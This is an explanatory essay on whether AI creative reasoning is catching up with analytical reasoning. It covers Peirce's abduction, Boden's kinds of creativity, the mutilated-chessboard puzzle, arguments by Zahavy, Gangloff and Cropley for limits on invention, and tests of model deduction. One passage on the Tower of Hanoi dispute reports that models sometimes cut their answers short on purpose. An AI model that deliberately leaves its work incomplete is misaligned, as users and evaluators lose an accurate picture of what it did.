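# Analytical and creative reasoning in AI systems, and whether the gap between them is closing

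## What analytical and creative reasoning are, and four meanings of the gap

Analytical reasoning means deriving an answer from given premises by known rules, as in long division or checking a tax return. Creative reasoning means reaching an answer or idea that is both new and valuable, by a step that the known rules did not dictate. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) notes that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, often remembered as the birth of artificial intelligence (AI), named creativity, invention and discovery among its aims. Yet a common view is that AI follows rules well but has few new ideas. Half a century after Dartmouth, Boden still found many people, including hard-headed scientists, who denied that a computer could ever be creative.

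Most of the argument today is about large language models, which are neural networks (programs with a very large number of adjustable values) that predict which piece of text comes next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting the values to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. Researchers call the result a base model. It only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding answers that human raters prefer and, in mathematics and programming, rewarding answers that an automatic check finds correct. The last method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checks it requires are much easier to write for sums than for poems or research ideas, which is one plausible reason to expect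 analytical skill to improve faster than creative skill.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Until about 1865, logicians mostly recognised two kinds of argument, deduction and induction. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) then distinguished a third, which he came to call abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains his division with an urn of balls and three statements: a rule (all the balls in this urn are red), a case (this handful came from this urn) and a result (this handful is red). Peirce derived the three kinds of inference by changing which two statements serve as premises.

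- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. If all the balls in the urn are red and this handful came from it, the handful must be red.
- Induction goes from the case and the result to the rule. The handful came from the urn and is red, so probably all the balls in the urn are red.
- Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. The urn holds only red balls and here is a red handful on the table, so perhaps it came from that urn.

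Only the deduction is certain. The next ball out of the urn could be blue, and the handful on the table could have come from somewhere else. Peirce also gave an example of abduction from his travels. After landing at a Turkish seaport, he met a man on horseback with four horsemen holding a canopy over his head. Peirce could think of nobody but the provincial governor who would receive such an honour, so he inferred that the man was the governor.

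In his later work, Peirce treated the three inferences as stages of scientific inquiry. The scientist proposes a hypothesis to explain something puzzling (abduction), works out what else would have to be true if it were correct (deduction), and tests those consequences by experiment (induction). If the test fails, the scientist thinks of another hypothesis.

That makes abduction look like the creative stage, and Peirce agreed, calling it "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his pattern for it. The first premise is that someone has observed a surprising fact, C. The second is that C would be expected if a hypothesis, A, were true. The conclusion is that there are grounds for suspecting A. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that A already appears in the second premise, so somebody must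 have thought of it before the inference begins. The pattern therefore explains why A deserves a closer look, but it doesn't explain where A came from.

Frankfurt's point seems right, and it matters for testing. A test in which a model picks the best of five explanations measures how well it selects, but not whether it could have come up with the right explanation unaided. Philosophers today mostly use "abduction" for assessing explanations, whereas Peirce placed it where theories are first conceived. Here the word means inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Whether AI can do that is in dispute. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) responds to a claim by the AI researcher Tom Zahavy that language models lack a mechanism for it.

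J. P. Guilford, who worked on creativity in the 1950s, gave psychologists a different pair of terms. Convergent thinking finds the single correct answer to a question. Divergent thinking produces many answers to an open question, such as what a brick could be used for, and many creativity tests use questions of this kind. These terms match analytical and creative reasoning only loosely. For example, a riddle has one right answer but no rule that leads to it, and a person can list fifty uses for a brick without thinking of a good one.

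### What counts as creative

Psychologists widely accept what they call the standard definition of creativity, that a creative product is both new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough, since a random string of letters is probably new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) reports that philosophers are less satisfied with this definition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject the value condition, arguing that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it killed its victims too quickly to serve its purpose and so was good for nothing. Maria Kronfeldner adds the condition that the maker must not have copied the idea.

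Others require an agent. A snowflake can be new and beautiful, but nobody calls it creative, because nobody made it. On this view, a language model that is not an agent would not be creative even if it produced a proof that mathematicians prize. Testing a model's answers could not settle whether it is creative in this sense, and nearly all the evidence about AI concerns answers. Boden set aside the question of whether a computer could "really" be creative. She considered it a philosophical question with no clear answer, separate from the factual question of whether a computer can produce work that looks creative.

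Boden distinguishes psychological creativity (P-creativity), which produces ideas that are new to the person who has them, from historical creativity (H-creativity), which produces ideas that nobody has had before. Calculus was P-creative for Newton whether or not Leibniz developed it first. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Boden thought P-creativity deserved the attention, because we have to understand it before we can understand H-creativity.

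She also divided creativity by how the new idea comes about:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new inside an accepted style or system of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Dickens called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar had always allowed such a pile of adjectives.
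- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that ideas become possible which were impossible before. Chemists took organic molecules to be open strings of atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring.

The boundary between exploring and transforming is not sharp, as Boden admitted. Even a trivial rule change permits something the old rules forbade, so someone has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. Some researchers describe transformation as exploration one level up, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden answered that the distinction survives because exploration leaves the starting rules alone, while transformation alters some of them. She also warned against looking down on the less radical kinds of creativity. Most of what historically creative artists and scientists do is exploration, and Mozart spent most of his time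 on it.

In 2009 she held that combination was the hardest kind of creativity for computers to model. A program could join stored concepts endlessly, but it lacked the knowledge of the world to pick out the interesting pairs. Language models learn from a vast range of human writing, so that obstacle is at least much lower than it was.

### The mutilated chessboard

A chessboard has 64 squares. If two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed, can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the remaining 62?

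A program can find out by trying every possibility, without needing an idea. Starting from the top left, it goes to each uncovered square in turn and lays a domino across that square and the one to its right. If the domino doesn't fit, the program tries it pointing downwards, and if that fails too, it removes the previous domino and tries that one's other position. Each of the 31 dominoes has at most two possible positions, so there are at most 2³¹, or about two billion, sequences to try, and the program abandons most of them early, when it reaches a dead end. It runs out of options without covering the board, so the answer is no.

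The other route is much shorter. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and no covering exists. The same argument works for a 100 by 100 board, where exhaustive search is hopeless.

The creative step is to introduce the colours, since the question would be the same on a plain white grid. The rest is counting, a form of deduction. This is why the puzzle interested John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, McCarthy (1964) observed that the problem is easy to state in the standard language of formal logic, but that the usual proof does not readily translate into it. He conjectured that programs for finding proofs would have great trouble with it. Dantchev (2000), in *A Tough Nut for Tree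 Resolution*, counts a version of the puzzle among the earliest hard problems proposed for such programs.

In a later note to his memo *A tough nut for proof procedures* (1964), McCarthy recalled that Shmuel Winograd had responded with a proof and called it non-creative, because it used no extraneous idea like colours. Others then competed to find an even less creative proof. Marvin Minsky's proof follows the diagonals, starting from a missing corner. The two squares on the diagonal next to that corner both need dominoes that reach into the next diagonal, which has three squares, so one square there is left to cover. The domino on that square must reach into the diagonal of four, leaving three, and so on. Exactly three dominoes reach into the long diagonal of eight from this side, and three more reach it from the opposite corner. The two squares left on that diagonal have no free neighbour,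 so they can't be covered.

Minsky's count doesn't mention colours, but all the squares on any one of these diagonals have the same colour, so the count implicitly follows the colouring. Somebody still had to think of looking at diagonals. Even readers who have the complete proofs can disagree about how much invention went into them, and so about whether Minsky's is less creative. The answer "no" alone gives no basis for judging, because search, colouring and diagonals all lead to it.

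A model can also get the answer by having read it, since the puzzle dates from 1946 and has been printed many times. Researchers call a model contaminated if its training data include a test's questions or answers. A contaminated model may reproduce both the right answer and the colouring argument, so asking for an explanation does not remove the problem. Such an answer would not be creative under Kronfeldner's condition, because the model copied it.

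Testers can guard against remembered answers by keeping questions secret, writing new ones after the model's training data was collected, or changing a well-known puzzle so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In the chessboard puzzle, for example, the dominoes always fit if the two missing squares have different colours, so a model that still replies "impossible" is probably repeating a remembered answer. None of these methods protects completely, because an old trick may solve a new question. Colouring arguments are now a standard technique in mathematics competitions, so a step that once took invention is now close to applying a known rule.

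### Four meanings of the gap

When people say that AI is closing the gap in creativity, or failing to, they may have any of four comparisons in mind:

- AI's creative performance against its own analytical performance
- AI against the average person
- AI against the best people
- the quality of AI's single ideas against the variety of many

These gaps can move in different directions at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system does better than 60 of every 100 people at analytical tasks and better than 50 of every 100 at creative ones. Some years later, its successor scores 99 and 70. The distance between the two abilities has grown from 10 points to 29. On creative tasks, AI has gone from level with the average person to 20 points ahead, and its distance from a person at the 99th percentile has shrunk from 49 points to 29. One observer could therefore correctly report that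 the gap is widening, another that it is closing, and a third that AI has already overtaken the average person.

Percentiles also have a ceiling, which can make a gap appear to close. If creative performance later rose to the 90th percentile while analytical performance stayed at the 99th, the difference would fall to 9 points, even if analytical ability had kept improving far beyond any human level. The comparison also treats creativity as one quantity. Gangloff argues that in mathematics it is several capacities, and that strength in one probably does not carry over to the others. If so, readers of a single creative score could miss that one capacity had improved a lot and another not at all.

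Comparing AI with either average people or the best people can mislead. Seymour Papert, an early AI researcher, used to warn of the "superhuman human fallacy", which is declaring that AI has failed because it cannot match the heights of human intelligence, when most people cannot match them either. Boden applied his warning to creativity. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a system that beats the average volunteer on a ten-minute test could also do what Kekulé did.

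Suppose a hundred people each write a plot for a story, and judges give the plots 5 out of 10 on average and count 60 different ones. A language model asked a hundred times writes plots that average 7 out of 10, but only 8 of them are different. The model is the better choice for someone who wants a single plot, but a publisher who needs fifty books should ask the people, because their plots have more variety. Researchers call the similarity of ideas across answers homogeneity. It can occur within one model or across several, and judges who rate ideas one at a time will not detect it.

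Each kind of evidence about AI applies to only some of these comparisons. Tests with one correct answer measure analytical performance if contamination has not inflated the scores, and puzzles with unfamiliar rules make it harder for a model to rely on memory. Creativity tests that people also take compare models with average people and can measure variety. Training experiments compare a model before and after training, so they can show what the training added or removed. Trials of research ideas compare models with experts, but the results depend on what judges consider novel. A solution to an open mathematical problem is good evidence of historical novelty because there was no published solution to copy, though it may use only known techniques. Theoretical arguments concern what a given kind of system could ever do, and forecasts show what people expect.

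## Theoretical arguments about recombination and new concepts

Three recent papers argue that AI systems face a limit on invention that would remain however large they grew, rather than a weakness that more training or computing power might fix. Tom Zahavy thinks language models cannot take the step by which Einstein reached the principles of general relativity. Silvère Gangloff thinks they cannot produce new kinds of mathematical object. David Cropley uses a formula to argue that their creativity is capped at about the level of a good amateur. All three describe models as recombining ideas or techniques that already exist.

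### Einstein's jump

Einstein once described discovery to his friend Maurice Solovine as a cycle. Sense experience leads, by an intuitive jump, to axioms, the unproved starting assumptions of a theory. Logic then leads from the axioms to consequences that scientists can compare with experience. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, identifies the jump with Peirce's abduction and argues roughly as follows:

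1. Language models have mastered induction, in the sense of finding statistical patterns in data, and are quickly mastering deduction, in the sense of formal proof.
2. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because almost no data called for a new theory of gravity.
3. Deduction could not have produced its axioms, because deduction needs axioms to start from.
4. Einstein reached the axioms by imagining a physical experience, and language models have no physical experience to draw on.
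5. Therefore language models cannot make the jump.

The historical record supports Zahavy's claim about the data. Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed (its inertial mass) equals its response to gravity (its gravitational mass), which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A program built to reduce prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Zahavy expects that it would also have added a planet to its model rather than curving space and time.

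Einstein started from a thought he had in 1907, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable from inside the lift, which became his equivalence principle. He completed the equations of general relativity only in November 1915. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come close to them in 1912–13, but gave up the right approach because they wrongly believed it failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest, and even find that mistake.

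According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can perform one form of abduction, choosing the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can invent a cause for which language has no template yet.

Zahavy's remedy is to let AI systems act on a world model, which is a program that simulates an environment. Google's Veo generates videos in which apples fall, but Zahavy thinks they fall only because unsupported objects usually fall in the training videos. Genie, another Google system, generates environments in which an agent can act and see what happens next. With a physically accurate successor to Genie, an AI system could cut the lift's cable and observe the result. Zahavy hopes this would give it a substitute for the sensations Einstein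 imagined.

The lack of prediction errors would stop a program that only fits curves to data, but Einstein was troubled by a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acted at a distance, while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy himself thinks an AI system could find such contradictions in the scientific literature, much as software finds bugs in code. So a system could have had a reason to look for a new theory even without prediction errors. Its main difficulty would be choosing the right way to resolve the conflict.

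It is also unclear how much a simulator would help with that. Newton's physics already predicted that objects in the accelerating lift would seem to fall together. Einstein's new step was to treat this apparent coincidence as a law of nature. A simulator could show an AI system the falling objects, but the system would still have to take that step, however accurate the simulator was. Zahavy calls this translation of simulation into axioms the critical bottleneck.

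Other critics ask whether abduction needs a body. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) cite Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of size *hν*, where *ν* is the radiation's frequency and *h* is a constant. They say he did so because classical physics made the absurd prediction that a hot object would emit infinite energy. Historians of physics often say instead that Planck wanted to derive a formula he had already found to fit new measurements. Bodily sensation played no part on either account, so the example counts against Zahavy's argument.

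Balani and Panda also report Yong Zheng-Xin's objection that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations without imagining a falling observer, by treating gravity as a force carried by massless particles called gravitons. This shows that there is more than one way to reach general relativity. But it is weak evidence that anyone could have discovered the theory that way, because Feynman started from quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1907, and he knew which equations he was trying to reach.

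Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, accepts that imagined sensation may be enough for some abduction but denies that it is always necessary. He describes "identity abduction", in which someone proposes that two separately developed structures are the same object and states which parts correspond. In the one episode he documents, a model received a figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves. It proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map mass from the bending of light, then checked the equivalence. Farmer doesn't claim that this shows general creativity, and proposes a benchmark with blinded runs and decoys to test for it. Zahavy could reply that the model invented no axiom, since both structures already existed. However, Einstein's equivalence principle also equated two things physicists already knew, inertial and gravitational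 mass.

Balani and Panda suggest that language models lack a physical penalty for being wrong, rather than a body. In their view, a system abandons a rule only if it suffers such a penalty, and a language model uses no more energy on a wrong answer than on a right one. They cite tests by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which one model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while its uncertainty about the next word barely changed. This is evidence that the model's confidence did not track its accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model was unable to give up a rule. One of Balani and Panda's historical examples also undermines their theory. Ludwig Boltzmann suffered greatly for defending the existence of atoms, but he was right, and his suffering came from his critics rather than from any error.

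Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested part of the jump experimentally. They gave fourteen models mathematical tables with a part missing, and constraints that ruled out the obvious way to fill it in. In their smallest example, the missing part is a set, and without the constraints, one element would be enough to complete the tables. The constraints allow at most three elements and require an operation that swaps some of them but leaves a particular one in place. The set must therefore have exactly three elements, one that stays in place and two that swap.

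Without the constraints, three of the models gave the obvious completion in 106 of 108 attempts on the main version of the task. With the constraints, the same three gave the correct completion in 159 of 162 attempts. So some models can reliably abandon a default answer when the rules exclude it. But the researchers supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, and working out what given constraints require is mostly deduction. Einstein had to find the constraint himself, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't show whether models can do that.

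### Turing, Galois and new kinds of object

Zahavy limited his proposal about world models to the physical sciences, and suggested that in mathematics the jump would need some other basis. Gangloff replies that mathematics has no single jump. He describes four mechanisms by which mathematicians have produced new concepts, and doesn't claim that the list is complete:

- Reflexive mathematics turns an existing practice into an object of study. George Boole did this with reasoning when he wrote an algebra of "and", "or" and "not".
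- Analogical mathematics imports a structure from the sciences. In the 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy, a quantity from physics, to distinguish abstract systems that no known method could tell apart.
- Problem-driven mathematics produces concepts in the course of solving a particular problem.
- Bridging connects distant fields. In work published in 2021, a machine learning model found a correlation between two kinds of measurement of knots, and it took a human mathematician to construct the theorem that explained it.

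Gangloff expects that skill will not carry over between these capacities. Within them, he also distinguishes finding an object of a known kind from introducing a new kind.

Gangloff's main example of reflexive mathematics is Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Turing wanted to prove that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether it is provable, so he needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure. He considered a human clerk who calculates by following fixed rules, and reduced the clerk's work to an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. Gangloff argues that a program could have scored proposed definitions by how many theorems followed from them. But somebody first had to see that mathematics could define the clerk's routine.

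His example of a new kind of object in problem-driven mathematics is Évariste Galois's work on equations. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula using arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some, such as *x*⁵ = 2, can still be solved using arithmetic and roots, while others, such as *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0, cannot. A longer list of examples would not explain the difference. Galois studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions that preserve the algebraic relations between them. These rearrangements form what mathematicians now call a group, and he showed that the group's structure determines whether the equation can be solved using arithmetic and roots.

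From such cases Gangloff builds an argument for a limit:

1. Current systems recombine known moves and search among candidates of a type that someone has already fixed.
2. However long such a search runs, it returns only members of that type.
3. Some mathematical inventions, such as Turing's machines and Galois's groups, introduce a new type.
4. Therefore current systems cannot make inventions of that sort at all, given any amount of time.

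Gangloff calls his account of current systems a conjecture drawn from a pattern. As of August 2026, he thought almost every headline result from AI systems that chose for themselves what to search for was an object of a kind that already had a name. His examples include FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that write programs and keep those that score well. They found better sets, bounds and algorithms for problems already defined as searches for those things. He also cites a study in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules of thumb instead of a general procedure. This evidence is indirect, as he says, and concerns a much simpler task.

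He says he would be proved wrong, and lose his bet, if an AI system proposed a new category of object, rather than a new member of an existing one, and the category's consequences later vindicated it. As a rough guide, he expects a new concept to be short and to make further results provable, whereas a new counterexample is typically long and useful only for its own problem. Mathematicians can apply this test only in hindsight.

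However, the conclusion depends on how broadly we describe the type. FunSearch works within a narrow type, but a language model writes text, and Turing's paper is a text. A model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible next word, so unless its settings exclude unlikely words, it could in principle write any definition, including Turing's. Random typing could too, so this possibility alone doesn't show mathematical ability. The important questions are how likely the system is to write the definition and whether it would then recognise that the definition was worth keeping.

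Gangloff insists that his claim is about what systems can reach, not about efficiency. But his best reply to the critics is that having read about a practice is different from noticing that it is worth formalising, which seems to me to be an argument about efficiency.

That may well be true of current models, but better training could change it. He also cites the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who found that AI systems search more widely than any mathematician but are worse at judging which approaches to drop. Such a search is wasteful, but it could still succeed.

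Turing's case is also less clear than Gangloff suggests. Other logicians were already looking for an exact definition of calculation, and Alonzo Church published one a few months before Turing. So the type "definition of calculation" already existed, though Turing's definition was new. Galois similarly built on earlier work by Joseph-Louis Lagrange and others on rearranging the solutions of equations.

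No measurements yet support the claim that the four mechanisms don't substitute for one another. Gangloff leaves open whether inventing groups and building a bridge between fields are the same constructive move in different circumstances. If they are, a system that learned the move in one setting might use it in the other. He recommends that test designers report results separately for each mechanism, which would help settle the question.

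### Cropley's ceiling

Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, makes the most precise claim of the three. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the reasoning. Cropley starts from the standard definition of creativity and multiplies its two parts, novelty and value, which he calls effectiveness. A language model assigns each possible next word a probability, *p*. After "The cat sat on the…", the word "mat" is likely and makes sense, but surprises nobody. "Red wrench" is surprising but makes little sense. Cropley therefore sets effectiveness equal to *p* and novelty equal to 1 − *p*, which gives

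creativity = *p*(1 − *p*) = ¼ − (*p* − ½)².

A square is never negative, so the result is never more than ¼, and it reaches ¼ only when *p* = ½. Creativity is 0.09 when *p* is either 0.1 or 0.9. Cropley places the maximum at the boundary between everyday and professional creativity. In the University of South Australia (2025) announcement of the study, he says that a language model "will always produce something average".

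The algebra is correct, but the ceiling comes entirely from defining novelty as 1 minus effectiveness. Any person or model scored this way can get at most 0.25. People can score higher in Cropley's comparison only because he lets their novelty and effectiveness vary separately, so someone with 0.9 for each gets 0.81. Researchers can score models the same way. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026), for example, describes a test in which a model lists ten words related to a cue and gets separate scores for how different the words are from each other and how well they fit the cue.

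Word probability is also a poor measure of an idea's novelty. "Benzene is a ring" consists of ordinary words, but the idea was new when Kekulé proposed it. An old idea can also be expressed in unlikely words, as in "The feline reposed upon the rug." *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) treats word choice as only one of several levels at which a text can be original, along with phrases and sentence structure.

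Applying the formula to whole passages doesn't help. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* explains that a model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces. If each of 100 words has a probability of 0.9, the passage's probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. By Cropley's definition, this very predictable passage would be almost perfectly novel and almost completely ineffective. The same idea can also be worded in thousands of ways, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings.

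The likely continuation is also not always the effective one. Suppose a model solves a hard problem correctly in 1 of 100 attempts. Cropley's formula gives the correct answer an effectiveness of 0.01, even though it works perfectly. If further training raises the model's success rate to 90%, the formula gives the solution a novelty of only 0.1, even if nobody has published it, because the formula measures how unlikely the solution is for the model rather than whether it is new to the world.

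Dolan notes some of these simplifications, including the linear relation between novelty and effectiveness. The study also assumes the model chooses words in standard ways, so it doesn't cover every prompting strategy or an editor who picks the best of many drafts. Cropley cites other studies in which AI stories and solutions ranked around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. Those results are evidence about the models tested, but they don't show that AI has a permanent ceiling.

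### The case that recombination is enough

The arguments for a limit also depend on human invention being more than recombination, which Arthur Koestler doubted. In *The Act of Creation* (1964) he argued that jokes, scientific discoveries and works of art all arise from "bisociation", or connecting two normally separate frames of thought. One of his examples is Archimedes, who needed to find the volume of a crown and noticed the water rising as he got into his bath. He was already familiar with measuring volumes and taking baths, and his discovery was to connect them. The Decoder reports that Zahavy uses the same story to show the importance of physical sensation, so the story gives little reason to prefer either view.

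In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined which pairs of journals appeared together in the references of 17.9 million research papers. They identified unusual pairs by comparing the real pairs with those in randomly reshuffled citations. Papers that cited mostly conventional pairs but included a few very unusual ones were the most likely to be highly cited. About 9 in 100 of them were among the top 5% by citations, nearly twice the expected share.

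This fits the idea that successful science adds an unexpected combination to a lot of familiar material. Models might do this well because they are trained on text from nearly every field. However, citations measure influence rather than originality, and a pair of journals shows only roughly where a paper's ideas came from. The study can't show whether the most original papers also contained concepts that were more than combinations.

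A stronger reply to Gangloff comes from biology. Evolution copies, mutates and recombines strings of DNA, all written in the same four chemical letters, yet it has produced eyes, wings and brains. A search over one fixed type of candidate can therefore produce new kinds of things. Something similar could happen in mathematics if a system repeatedly found the same pattern in its proofs, named it and used the named object in further proofs. Each new object would add to the concepts it could build on. Boden's transformational creativity might then result from a long series of smaller steps.

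But evolution had billions of years, and the environment tested every organism automatically. A mathematical system has to choose which of countless possible definitions to develop, often long before any of them has proved useful. Koestler's theory makes it easy to name the two frames that a discovery connected once it has been made, but it gives no guidance about which of the millions of other pairs to try.

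### What would separate the two views

Past inventions are unlikely to settle the matter, since people can describe almost any invention afterwards as a recombination, but the two views make different predictions. If Gangloff is right, more computing power will produce more and better objects of the kinds that problems specify, but no new kinds that mathematicians go on to use. If recombination is enough, useful new kinds should eventually appear, and more often as systems search longer and judge better.

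The most informative observation would be an AI system that is given a problem, but not told what kind of object to look for, and introduces a short definition of its own that allows mathematicians to prove other results they had been unable to prove. One clear case would refute Gangloff's claim of impossibility. Years without one would make his claim more plausible but could not prove it.

Researchers would also have to show that the definition came from the system. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel points out that nobody can verify the novelty of a model's findings when its training data are closed and unsearchable. Researchers would need a full record of the prompts too, because a mathematician's hint could contain the decisive idea.

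A suitable test of Zahavy's argument would be to train a model only on texts written before 1907 and ask it to reconcile gravity with special relativity. If the model proposed the equivalence principle, it could not have remembered it from those texts. Failure would be harder to interpret, because so little text survives from before 1907 that the model might simply be weak. Researchers could reduce that problem by giving one copy of the model an interactive simulator and leaving another with text alone. If only the copy with the simulator found the principle, Zahavy's remedy of simulated experience would look promising. If the text-only copy also found it, he would be wrong that reaching such a principle requires simulated experience.

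## Tests of deduction and closed-answer mathematics

Zahavy assumes that language models are quickly mastering deduction. As recently as 2025, many researchers doubted this. Models did well on standard tests, but their scores fell when researchers changed the rules, reworded the questions or made the puzzles longer. Since then, scores in competition and research-level mathematics have risen very fast. In all these tests, the examiners already know the right answer or at least have a rule for checking it.

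### Altered rules and reworded problems

In ordinary base-10 addition we carry when a column reaches ten, but in base 9 we carry at nine, so 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. Adapting to this takes an understanding of carrying, not just memorised sums. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this difference to test how much a model's skill depended on familiar conditions. They took 11 tasks, including addition, programming, chess and guitar chords, and changed an assumption in each while keeping the reasoning the same. For example, they swapped the knights and bishops in the starting position of chess, and invented a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero.

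The researchers also checked that the models had understood each new rule, for example by asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, still did consistently and substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the usual versions. The four models tested mostly beat chance on these tasks, so they had learned something general, but they also relied on methods that worked only under the usual conditions.

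One of the 11 tasks was deduction from premises that contradict common sense. For example, if all mammals can fly and dogs are mammals, then dogs can fly. This argument is valid even though its conclusion is false, because the conclusion follows from the premises. Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises of existing logic problems in this way, and GPT-4 again got fewer right. People also tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so this weakness isn't unique to models.

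Tests of school mathematics gave a similar result. GSM8K is a popular set of word problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The solutions needed the same steps, yet most of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on typical new versions, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied from one set of versions to the next, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's small model Gemma2-9B.

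Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem lowered scores the most, by up to 65%. Suppose Sam picks 20 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are small. Sam has 50 apples, but a model might subtract the five.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Changing the numbers in the problems gave only weak evidence of such a general limit, since it barely affected GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested. The errors caused by adding irrelevant details are better evidence, but nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model trained on such problems could have learned to use them all.

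The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published results on either test, so the scores only describe earlier models. The closest recent evidence is the experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which some models reliably gave up an obvious answer. Wu and colleagues were looking for the same flexibility, but on a different task.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs that get smaller towards the top. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move ten discs, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, then the largest disc to its destination, then the nine on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disc takes one move, so *n* discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 for ten discs. The same method works for any number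 of discs, but each extra disc adds more chances to make a mistake.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight discs, which take at least 127 and 255 moves. Near that point they also wrote less working, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

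Lawsen replied the same month. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made three main objections:

- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the researchers had marked models as failing when they didn't find a way.
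- Models sometimes shortened their answers on purpose. One wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
- Several models succeeded with 15 discs when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, instead of the moves themselves. He ran only a few trials.

Lawsen was right about the river crossings, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases from a revised version. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. However, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably get 100 pairs across in a boat for four, using up to 200 moves. A longer solution is not necessarily harder to find, since the model had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences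 work.

Output limits explain less of the models' failure. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens (pieces of text), so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for a 12-disc solution. But the models failed at eight discs, typically making their first illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves required. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept each answer short by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight discs. In the baseline test of *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models always wrote out their solutions in full.

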